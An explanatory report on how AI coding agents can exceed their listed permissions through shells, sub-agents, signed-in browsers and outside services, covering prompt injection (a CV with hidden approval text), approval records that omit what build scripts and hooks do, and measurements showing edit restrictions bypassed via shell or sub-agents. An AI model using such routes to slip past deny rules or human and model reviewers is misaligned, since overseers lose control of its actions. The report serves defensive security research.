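# What AI agents can do through intermediaries that their permissions do not list

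## Permission, authority and the programs in between

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. The model produces a request, such as to read a file. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then produces its next request. "The model does not touch your machine directly," according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page on one such agent. Each tool performs one kind of action, such as reading files, editing them, running commands or fetching web pages. Coding agents, which write and test software, have a wide set of tools. *Lingering Authority* (2026) lists repositories, tests, shells, package managers, network clients and version control.

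People who deploy agents limit them with a permission system. Each entry in the system, called a grant, states that a named party may do a named thing. An agent's permissions are what it may do directly under its grants. It can often bring about more than that, because a command, a second agent, a signed-in browser or an outside service may act on its request with rights of its own. In computer security, everything the agent can bring about, directly or through others, is called its authority. The reasons authority differs from permission were familiar in the field long before language models had tools.

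### A permission list for a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The entries below come from UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, lecture slides that teach students to write their own permission lists. "Bash" is the shell, which runs typed commands, and "git" keeps the history of a code project.

| Entry | Effect |
|---|---|
| allow `Read`, `Grep` | The agent may read and search files without asking. |
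| allow `Bash(git status*)` | The agent may run the command that shows which files have changed. |
| ask `Bash(git push*)` | A person must approve before the agent uploads code to a shared repository. |
| deny `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | The file-reading tool refuses the folder that holds the user's login keys. |
| deny `Bash(sudo*)` | The shell tool refuses commands that begin by asking for administrator rights. |

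Claude Code checks the deny entries first, then the ask entries, then the allow entries, and applies the first one that matches. Similar entries cover fetching web pages, calling sub-agents (agents that another agent starts or calls to do part of a task), and using tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program applies these rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt can affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

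The permission list does limit what an agent can do, but each entry applies to a tool call, and a tool call can start other programs.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example of this problem is a story in *The Confused Deputy*, which the systems architect Norm Hardy published in 1988. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and places it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

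Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were also in that directory.

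A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's license and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user could run the compiler and choose where the debugging output went, but had no right to write to the billing file. The compiler ran with the user's rights and also with the license. When the request arrived, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file and correctly found that it could. No check tested whether the user, for whom the compiler was writing, had the right to write there. The compiler could not have told the operating system that it was writing for the user, because a request to open a file had no place for that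 information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but other files there were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler for every new one. The code was correct until the staff added the license, and nobody could have seen that this made it wrong without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

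A program in this position, led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them, is a confused deputy. The license is a case of ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to whatever a program does without being named in the request. Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by selecting which of its two sets of rights to use. This worked for the compiler, but other applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and things other than files also needed protection.

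Programs on desktop computers also normally run with ambient authority. Miller and Shapiro show this in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) with two Unix commands that each copy one file to another. The first, `cp`, receives two file names as text and must open the files itself. Since the user might type any name, `cp` has to run with the right to open everything the user can open. In the second, the user's shell opens both files and gives the program `cat` references to them. `cat` needs only those references to copy the file, but on a normal system it still gets the user's full rights.

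Such a reference works like a capability token, which cannot be forged and both names a resource and carries the right to use it. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, a textbook chapter, describes systems in which each program has a list of these tokens and selects one each time it acts on a resource. Tokens would have prevented the accident at Tymshare. The compiler would have held one token for the statistics file, and the user would have had to supply another for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not have directed the output there.

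### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's definitions matter most for agents. A program's permissions are what it may do to the things it can access directly, while its authority also includes the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed.

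In the doctoral thesis *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) reverses the example so that Bob writes. Bob can write to the file through Alice only if he has permission to talk to her, she has permission to write to the file, and she chooses to write there whatever he asks. The third condition concerns Alice's behaviour, which no list of permissions contains. If Alice starts refusing Bob's requests, he loses his authority over the file, even though neither list changes. Conversely, adding a feature to a program can widen the authority of everyone allowed to call it, without anyone editing a grant.

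This is why Miller calls any analysis that looks only at permissions "unsafe". It can report that Bob has no access to a file when he can change it through Alice. We cannot predict exactly what every program will do, so formal models of how rights spread compute upper bounds instead.

A gap between permission and authority may be intentional. Alan Karp, a computer scientist, gave an example in reply to Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capability systems. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but the server shows its contents to every visitor who asks. Visitors therefore have the authority to see a file they have no permission to read, which is the purpose of a home page. Someone who checked only the permissions might think the file could hold secrets. Miller, in the same thread, described the confused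 deputy as one of many bugs in which a party's actual authority exceeds what somebody intended. If an agent can reach more than its list of permissions shows, then to judge whether that is a fault, one also has to know what the person who wrote the list intended.

Miller and Shapiro point out that the old advice to give each program the "least privilege" it needs could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different. An agent whose only permission is to run any shell command has a very short list of permissions but may have enormous authority.

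What counts as a permission also depends on the level one looks at. Claude Code's list sets rules for the model's tool calls, and the operating system has its own rules, normally those of the user's account, for each process that a tool call starts. The list can therefore deny the model access to a file that the operating system would let the process read. Miller describes permission as "relative to a frame of reference" and authority as "invariant". Whether the agent can get the file's contents does not depend on which set of rules one reads.

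### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is used in three ways here. People who write about AI use it for a model's skill, as in "better coding capabilities", which this report calls "ability". In computer security, a capability is the token described above. The word can also mean an effect within an agent's reach, such as deleting a backup, which this report calls "authority". *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures authority directly, with a fixed list of outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. The three do not always go together. A weak model with an administrator's shell can delete far more than a very able model with no tools.

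### Two controls and four routes

Request mediation means checking each request before it runs, for example by matching it against a list of rules or asking the user to approve it. It controls whether a command starts, but not what the command does once it is running.

A resource boundary, such as a sandbox, limits what any running program can reach, no matter which request started it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the boundary also applies to git, package managers and test runners that the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

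An intermediary is a program, agent, service or person that uses its own rights to act on an agent's request. Transitive access is access that an agent has only through one or more intermediaries. Agents get it mainly in four ways.

The shell is the plainest example of such an intermediary. If a developer lets an agent run a project's tests, the permission names one command, but the tests are a program. Unless a sandbox stops them, they can open any file and contact any server that the developer's account can. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for a file does not stop a script that opens the file itself, and withholding the web-fetching tool does not block network access if the agent can still use the shell. Approval prompts have the same weakness. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) examines records that name an approved build command exactly but omit an effect of the workflow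 it starts. A sandbox around the shell helps, but in Claude Code it covers only shell commands and their child processes, not the built-in file-reading tool, so the University of Vermont advises its users to configure both the sandbox and the permission rules carefully.

An agent can also act beyond its listed permissions through a sub-agent. For example, an agent that may only read files could ask another agent, which may edit them, to correct a spelling mistake on a web page. The page would change without the first agent using an editing tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories. Some systems guard against this by attenuation, which means passing on a right only in equal or narrower form.

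An agent working in a signed-in browser can act with the user's rights. For example, a user might ask an agent to look up a delivery date in a browser that is already signed in to webmail. The agent's permissions may cover only clicking and typing, but if it clicks "send", the mail service treats the action as the user's own because the browser attaches the user's session to the request.

The last route is an outside API, which lets a program make requests to another organization's service. For example, when an agent with access to a calendar adds a lunch appointment with four guests, the calendar service emails each of them an invitation, even though the agent's permissions don't list email. The service sends the invitations with its own rights, as it does for every user, and its operator could change that behaviour without any change to the agent's permissions.

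### Instructions from any text

None of this strictly needs a language model, and an agent can be a confused deputy in the same way as older programs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is a confused deputy when it uses its own right to a resource on behalf of a user who has no right to it. The case is the same as Hardy's compiler, with a salary database in place of the billing file, and checking the user's own rights would prevent it.

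Language models also let someone other than the user give the instruction. Hardy's culprit could influence only the name of an output file, because code fixed the rest of the compiler's behaviour. A model takes its instructions as text, and the emails, web pages and documents it works on are also text. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that gets the agent to follow someone else's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The check from the salary example would not stop this, because the recruiter is allowed to approve candidates. The pair (user, target) is therefore in R, and the test does not take the candidate into account.

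David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that this weakness may never be completely fixed. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and filters make an attack less likely to work but do not create that separation, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. *DelegateGuard* (2026) similarly treats agents as a new case of Hardy's problem, which an attacker can now exploit through the content the agent was asked to read.

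The practical advice is to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to limit what it can do. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from some party, its rights should drop to the rights of that party. Following this rule makes an assistant less useful, since while reading a stranger's email it would have only the stranger's rights and could not answer in the user's name. Developers also cannot apply the rule from the permission list alone. If the agent can still run a test suite or call a sub-agent while it reads that email, the stranger may be able to do whatever those intermediaries can do.

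## Approving a build command: what the record omits

Many coding agents ask a person before they run a shell command. In Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command `npm test`. The user can approve once, refuse, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for later commands that begin the same way. The prompt does not list what the tests do. npm, a package manager for JavaScript projects, runs whatever the project's `package.json` file specifies under `test`.

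*Agent Approval Laundering* calls this omission approval laundering and compares the contents of approval records with what the approved commands then did. Despite the name, it requires no deception, because ordinary developer tools routinely start other programs.

### A package install and a documentation lookup

The paper's first example comes from Vite, a widely used tool for building websites. An agent working on Vite's code asked to install the packages the project depends on, and Claude Code showed the exact install command. After the approval, the package manager also ran the project's `postinstall` script, and the run left a new file in the folder of installed packages. The researchers coded the approval as covering one kind of effect, starting a process, but the run also wrote files.

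Most developers would expect an install to write files, so they can fill this gap in the record from general knowledge. They would also expect network use, which the researchers did not observe in this run.

General knowledge does not help with the second example. Two agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, each called a documentation tool through MCP in a public code repository. The records named the tool correctly, but the tool contacted a remote server to answer, so the call used the network as well as MCP. Some MCP tools run on the user's own machine and others run elsewhere, and a tool's name does not show which. The project's 123-byte `.mcp.json` file showed where this one ran, and anyone could have read it before approving.

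### What a complete record would contain

To say exactly when a record is complete, the researchers sort effects into six classes:

- starting a process
- changing a file
- changing the environment, meaning settings that last for the session or longer
- using the network
- using a container, which is a sealed-off package for running software
- using an MCP capability

They then define the execution closure of an approved command as the set of all runs it could lead to, given the project's files, the tool versions and the state of the workspace at the moment of decision. A run starts with the approved command and ends when the workflow finishes, goes idle, or reaches another request that is checked separately. If the workflow crashes, whatever it did before the crash still counts.

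An approval is "closure-bound" when its record lists every effect class of every run in the closure. In symbols, with *C* for the closure, Eff(*t*) for the effect classes of a run *t*, and Rep(*p*) for those listed in the record *p*:

Eff(*t*) ⊆ Rep(*p*) for every *t* in *C*

A record must list every effect that any run could have, but it may also list effects that never occur. A record that listed all six classes for every command would always pass and would be useless, so the researchers also measure how many of the listed effects actually occur. One run with an unlisted effect shows that a record is incomplete, but a run without one doesn't rule out unlisted effects in other runs in the closure.

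Many omissions are harmless. The paper counts an omission as an authorization failure only if a policy fixed in advance would have required a different decision had the record included the missing effect. Such a failure can be accidental. It can also be deliberate, when someone who controls a script, such as a contributor to the repository or the developer of a package it uses, adds the effect to the script while the command's text stays the same.

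### Two scripts behind `npm run build`

The command `npm run build` makes npm run the "build" entry in `package.json`. Suppose that entry runs `build.js`, and a company lets its agents start processes and write files but forbids them to use the network. In one copy of the project, `build.js` writes a file, and in another it writes the same file and then contacts a server. The company's policy requires approving the first build and refusing the second, but the approval mechanism receives only the text `npm run build` both times.

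A fixed rule gives the same answer for both builds, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding chance does not help. If the mechanism approves with probability *x*, it handles the local build correctly with probability *x* and the network build correctly with probability 1 − *x*. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1. For example, a mechanism that approves the local build nine times out of ten also approves the network build nine times out of ten.

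This is the indistinguishability lemma of *Agent Approval Laundering*, applied to one command. In general, if two runs require different decisions but the deciding policy has identical information in both, no rule that relies on the record alone can guarantee the correct decision in each.

The mathematics is simple, and the result depends almost entirely on the premise that the inputs are identical. A policy that also reads `build.js` receives different inputs for the two builds, so the lemma no longer applies. Nor does it apply to a developer who wrote `build.js` last week and so knows something the prompt does not contain. When nobody has such knowledge, the mechanism can assume that every build may use the network, ask again when a build tries to use it, refuse the build, or confine the build so that it cannot reach the network.

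The researchers also created both projects and ran their builds. The projects had the same `package.json`, and the second project's script called an address on the same computer instead of an outside server. A model of approval based on the command's text allowed both builds. A model based on general knowledge of the command also allowed both, predicting only that each would start a process. A check that read the project's files beforehand allowed the local build and refused the one that used the network. Even the local build wrote a file that the command's text did not imply, but the policy permits writing files, so this omission did not affect the decision.

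The researchers wrote both scripts themselves and modelled the command-only approval rather than observing it in a product. The pair therefore shows that the lemma's premise can hold in practice, but not how often it does.

### Gaps in 111 records

The paper's measurements come from the Approval-to-Action Security Benchmark. For each case, the benchmark keeps the approval request and the relevant project files as they stood before the run, then adds evidence of what happened, such as transcripts and lists of changed files. The researchers made 149 attempts and kept the latest successful one for each combination of agent and task, which left 111 records. These cover nine ways one command can start further code, including npm scripts, Git hooks (programs that Git runs at set moments, such as before a commit), Docker builds, and test files that run code as soon as a test runner loads them.

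The researchers then asked how many records omit at least one observed effect class under three assumptions about what the reviewer knows.

| Records | Total | The request as shown | Plus what the command generally does | Plus the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases built by the researchers | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Control cases repeated across five agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs of real projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
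| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The control cases test whether the researchers' method of capturing prompts from different products creates gaps by itself, and it created none. These cases make up over a third of the total, so "40 of 111" is a poor guide to everyday work. The 11 runs on real projects don't measure how common the gap is either, because the researchers chose the projects, before running anything, from a scan of nine public repositories for files that make a command start further code. The runs do show that the gap also occurs outside artificial tests. It appeared in 10 of the 11, in well-known software such as webpack, pip, Flask and Visual Studio Code. In the remaining run, the MCP tool never became available.

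General knowledge of the command reduces the number of gaps from 40 to 17, which is the least surprising result in the table. The drop depends on coding a displayed command only as "process", and in the real projects the missing effect was mostly that an install or build wrote files. The remaining 17 gaps are more informative, because a reviewer who understood the command would still have been wrong. They include all six gaps in MCP calls but none of the gaps in Python builds, Rust builds, Docker builds or Git hooks.

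None of the 40 gaps meets the paper's own standard for a fully proven case. That standard requires evidence that the product permitted the exact command, that the record was tied beforehand to the exact scripts, tools and starting state, and that the observed run followed from that approval. Eight gaps have evidence of permission. The researchers attribute the failure to meet the full standard to missing evidence from the time of the runs, and did not find evidence to the contrary. The benchmark shows that records were incomplete, but it does not strictly prove that any completed approval failed.

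*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a second paper with nearly the same name, comes closer to a live demonstration. It uses the term more broadly, for six ways Claude Code can carry out something other than what a person approved. In one experiment, the approved command was `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. The repository had a hook that added all changed files to every commit. The agent was doing a harmless clean-up task, had read nothing malicious, and issued exactly the approved command. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a scratch file that the approval did not cover. Wang planted the hook, so the 45% rate does not estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

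The same study tested a stricter form of approval, which used a cryptographic token to tie each approval to the person, agent, session, tool, exact arguments, scope and expiry time. The token stopped a different agent from using an approval. With the commit hook, it changed the outcome in one run of 20, which is not a significant difference. Every field matched because the agent ran the approved command. A stricter check of the command does not prevent effects that the command's text does not determine.

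### The objection that a person could have typed it

A developer who types `npm run build` runs the same scripts with the same effects, and no record exists. On this view, the paper describes an old property of build tools and wrongly attributes it to agents.

*Agent Approval Laundering* grants the first half of the objection, that what a command expands into does not depend on who typed it. But the paper measures a separate approval step, which a person at a keyboard does not have. This step comes before the command runs and leaves a record for later policies and audits to use. The question is whether it includes the information needed for the approval decision.

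When a user of Claude Code chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test`, the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the repository. According to Anthropic, the product offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, where "everything" means commands. The rule matches the text of a command, so it still applies after someone, possibly the agent itself, has edited the script that the command runs. A person who typed the command would make a new decision each time.

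Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person approving commands with an automated check. Entering this mode suspends saved rules known to allow arbitrary code, according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These include rules that allow blanket shell access, interpreters such as Python, and the run commands of package managers. Claude Code lets an agent change directory or run read-only git commands without asking, but it asks when one command line moves to a different directory and then runs git, because git might execute that directory's hooks.

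The objection is right in one respect: the remedy need not lie with the agent. Version 10 of pnpm, the package manager in the Vite example, runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies only if the project's settings permit them, which protects both people and agents.

### Predicting effects before the decision

To fix this, the paper proposes an effect-bound record. Before anyone decides whether to approve the command, a program reads the files that determine what it will start: `package.json`, Python and Rust build settings, Dockerfiles, editor tasks, MCP settings, Git hooks, and the scripts they refer to. The program predicts the effect classes and writes them into the record, together with the command and a digital fingerprint of each file it used. Evidence from the run goes into the record afterwards but cannot alter the prediction. If the files have changed by the time the command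 runs, the old approval does not cover the new content. The whole check took about 81 milliseconds in a typical run as an add-on to Claude Code.

The researchers improved the predictor on one group of projects, froze it, and tested it on 18 workflows from 18 repositories outside that group. Each of the nine mechanisms had one case expected to show extra effects and one low-risk control. One workflow failed during setup, leaving 17 to score. Recall is the share of real effects that were predicted, and precision is the share of predicted effects that were real.

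| Measure | Command only | With project files |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | .770 | .926 |
| Average precision | .941 | .941 |
| Workflows predicted exactly | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects missing from the records | 10 | 3 |

All of the improvement came in the cases expected to show extra effects, where missing effects fell from eight to one. In the controls, the number of missing effects stayed at two. The holdout contains no case designed to change the environment, and the researchers did not measure that class, so the figures cover only five of the six classes.

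The better records led to many more approval requests. The policy that the researchers fixed in advance requires another approval whenever the files reveal a further script, an added effect or a warning, which happened in 17 of the 18 cases. In 9 of the 17 workflows that ran, nothing happened beyond what the command alone implied, so the extra request gained nothing. The researchers then replayed the same data with a looser rule that requires another approval only for added effects and warnings. This rule led to requests in 7 of the 18 cases, but it required no further approval in 2 of the 7 workflows where the command-only record had missed something. The trade-off between requests and misses remains a rough guess because there were so few cases and the researchers tried the looser rule after the results were in.

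A harder test used the network version of `build.js`. The researchers rewrote it in five ways and ran each version through a gate that used the predictions. The gate blocked three and wrongly allowed two, both of which made contact. Five variants are too few to estimate an error rate. But this small test is better evidence about deliberate attacks than the .926 from the holdout, because the holdout drew on ordinary repositories, while an attacker can write the script to hide its effect.

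The labels are coarse. "Network" covers both a download from the usual package server and an upload of the company's source code to a stranger. "File" covers both a build folder and a sensitive settings file. In the holdout, a file effect meant that a run had created, changed or deleted something, so a script that only read a password file would have had no file effect. These labels are enough for a company that forbids all network use, but a company that wants to allow some destinations and forbid others needs details that the record does not have.

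### What people do with approval prompts

More permission prompts help only if people read them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August. The high rate alone is little evidence that users aren't reading, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reader would also accept most prompts. It is more suggestive that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

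Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at stake, and Anthropic used the result to argue for the automated check it was making the default. The testers could at least see the dangerous command, whereas a prompt to approve `npm run build` doesn't show the commands in the script it runs, so even an attentive reader couldn't spot a dangerous one from the prompt.

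Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading secrets, without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only 20% kept or checked logs of what their agents did, so in most of these projects few people would have read an incomplete record.

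Part of the problem is how little information approval prompts contain. Most products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts behind 31 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, and are much less sure of what agents do out of view.

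An effect-bound record would improve the prompt, but people can still make bad decisions when the prompt is clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately still approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%. Excluding a harmless call to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed, they approved about a third of the rest, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

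Many users also stop the prompts. In a small study by Salerno and colleagues, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, so the researchers warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of the company's users had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Such a rule approves any Python program, including ones written later.

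Both companies now offer to replace the human reviewer with a model. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, without tiring. But the lemma also applies to a model. According to Anthropic's description in March, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, which keeps text the agent has read from influencing the review. The reviewer can judge the contents of `build.js` if the agent wrote the file during the session, because they appear in the tool calls. If the file was already in the repository, the reviewer receives the same input for the local build and the network build.

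By August, Anthropic had begun giving the reviewer more information for certain commands. It now tells the reviewer which changes are at risk before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before an upload. Neither addition would let the reviewer distinguish between the two build scripts.

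## Three coding agents measured by the outcomes they can reach

Refusing a command does not always prevent its result. If a user stops an agent from changing a file with its editing tool, the agent may be able to make the same change from the shell, or start a sub-agent that can edit. Even a complete approval record would not show this, because it covers one command at a time. The alternative is to start from the result and look for every way the agent could reach it.

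*AuthorityLens*, by Chen and colleagues, measures the outcomes that three coding agents can reach when running on a developer's own computer: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and the open-source OpenCode. Each agent has several modes, which differ in what it may do without asking. The researchers compared 13 configurations, counting the modes and an optional reviewer in Gemini CLI, against one list of 599 outcomes.

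### The list of outcomes

The list, Agent-599, has seven themes. The largest are files and content (146 outcomes), execution environments (107), and software development and delivery (99). The others cover network and service operations, identity and access, data systems, and business applications.

Each entry describes a result and what counts as achieving it, whichever tool the agent uses. For example, reading a project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, means obtaining its contents, not just its name. A deployment counts only if the running application changes. Replacing a credential means activating the new one and retiring the old one.

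An entry also specifies the agent's environment, including the user account, the installed programs and any existing logins. If a program on the computer is signed in to an outside service, the agent may use that program, and the person who signed in earlier does not count as taking part. The list therefore includes access that an agent has only through an intermediary.

To find the routes, the researchers read the source code of one version of each product and then carried out the operations in test environments with made-up data and credentials. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves. The results show what each product would let an agent do, but a model in ordinary use might never try most of it. For each of the 7,787 combinations of outcome and configuration, the researchers recorded either a route that worked or the reasons none did.

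### Minimal sufficient coalitions

A principal is a party that has its own rights and can be held responsible for how it uses them. In a coding agent, the user who approves requests, the assistant that carries them out and a model that reviews them are three principals. A sandbox is not a principal, because it only enforces fixed rules.

The paper explains its central idea with three banks. The outcome is that compensation reaches a client's account.

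- In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can pay the client.
- In bank B, the case handler can pay the client directly.
- In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one.

A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring the outcome about without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. Bank A has no such coalition. Bank B has one, the case handler alone. Bank C has one, the case handler and the payment reviewer together. Adding a bystander to either group would leave it sufficient but no longer minimal.

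An outcome can have several minimal coalitions. Suppose bank C hires a manager who can pay clients directly. The manager is now a minimal coalition of one, and the handler and reviewer are still a minimal coalition of two, since neither can pay clients alone. One person can now make a payment, although the handler's own permissions have not changed.

The same can happen in a coding agent while it runs, because the assistant can start sub-agents with their own rights. The researchers therefore collected the minimal coalitions from every situation that a configuration allows. The size of the smallest one is the number of principals the configuration requires. If an outcome normally needs the user's approval but some sub-agent could achieve it alone, the configuration requires only one principal.

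### Three formulas

System Authority, *v*, is the share of the list that a configuration can reach. Write *X* for the list and *R* for the outcomes that have at least one coalition:

*v* = |*R*| / |*X*|

Authority Separation, *m̄*, is the average number of principals that an outcome requires. With *m*(*x*) for the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*:

*m̄* = (sum of *m*(*x*) over all *x* in *R*) / |*R*|

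Principal Authority, *a*(*p*), measures how much one principal can do. With *d*(*p*, *x*) for the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes principal *p*:

*a*(*p*) = (sum of 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*) over all *x* in *X*) / |*X*|

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition. If the payment were the only outcome on the list, the case handler would score 0 in bank A, 1 in bank B and 1/2 in bank C.

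When Codex asks the user for approval, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. That makes 597 of 599, so *v* is 0.997. The average requirement is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.467. The assistant's Principal Authority is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

and the user's is (279/2) / 599, or 0.233.

A positive score means that a principal is necessary on some route, though there may be other routes without it. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so in the bank with a manager, the handler and reviewer still score 1/2 each, although the manager scores 1 and can bypass both.

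| Configuration | Outcomes reached | By one principal | Needing two | Needing three | Authority Separation | Assistant's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
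| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

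### Full Access in Codex

Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can by default edit files and run commands in its workspace, but it must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, which would seem to let the agent reach many more outcomes.

Full Access adds two outcomes to those Codex can reach. Codex can already do nearly everything on the list if someone approves it, because an approved command can run outside the sandbox. Full Access mainly removes the need for approval, which raises the share of reachable outcomes that Codex can achieve alone from 53% to 100%.

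The two additional outcomes are changing a password through an administrator's already open terminal and activating a group membership in an existing session. Codex can start a new process outside the sandbox with approval, but approval does not lift the restrictions on a process already running.

In the Auto configuration, a model called Guardian replaces the user as reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The measurements are consistent with this, since the assistant can still achieve the same number of outcomes alone and the other 279 still require a second principal.

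Of the 597 outcomes System Authority counts in Ask, the user can refuse 279, so it does not measure what an agent could do against its user's wishes. The number of outcomes the agent can achieve alone is more useful to someone worried about an agent that has read a prompt injection.

### Two versions of Plan mode

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before anyone makes them. Both modes restrict editing, but their measurements are very different.

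OpenCode's Plan mode denies the agent ordinary use of the file-editing tool. But "shell commands are not generally denied," according to OpenCode's July 2026 documentation, and the agent can use them to change files. It can also start a sub-agent with the settings of Build, the normal working mode, and that sub-agent may use the editing tool. An agent can reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan as in Build. In both modes, a single agent can achieve every one of them, and the user's Principal Authority is zero.

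According to OpenCode's *Security* policy, as reproduced in a fork of the project, the permission system exists to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and does not provide isolation. The policy recommends a container for users who need isolation. Plan mode can still be useful with an agent that follows its instructions, since it makes planning the default, but it offers little protection if the agent starts following someone else's instructions.

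Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell. Google's *Plan Mode* lists the only tools allowed: the agent can read and search files, search the web, ask the user questions, call two research sub-agents, use read-only MCP tools and write its own plan files. Without the shell, the agent can reach 76 outcomes instead of 552. Most of the 76 are reads, and the agent can no longer delete files. Adding the reviewing model restores none of the lost outcomes, because it can only approve requests that the agent has a tool to carry out.

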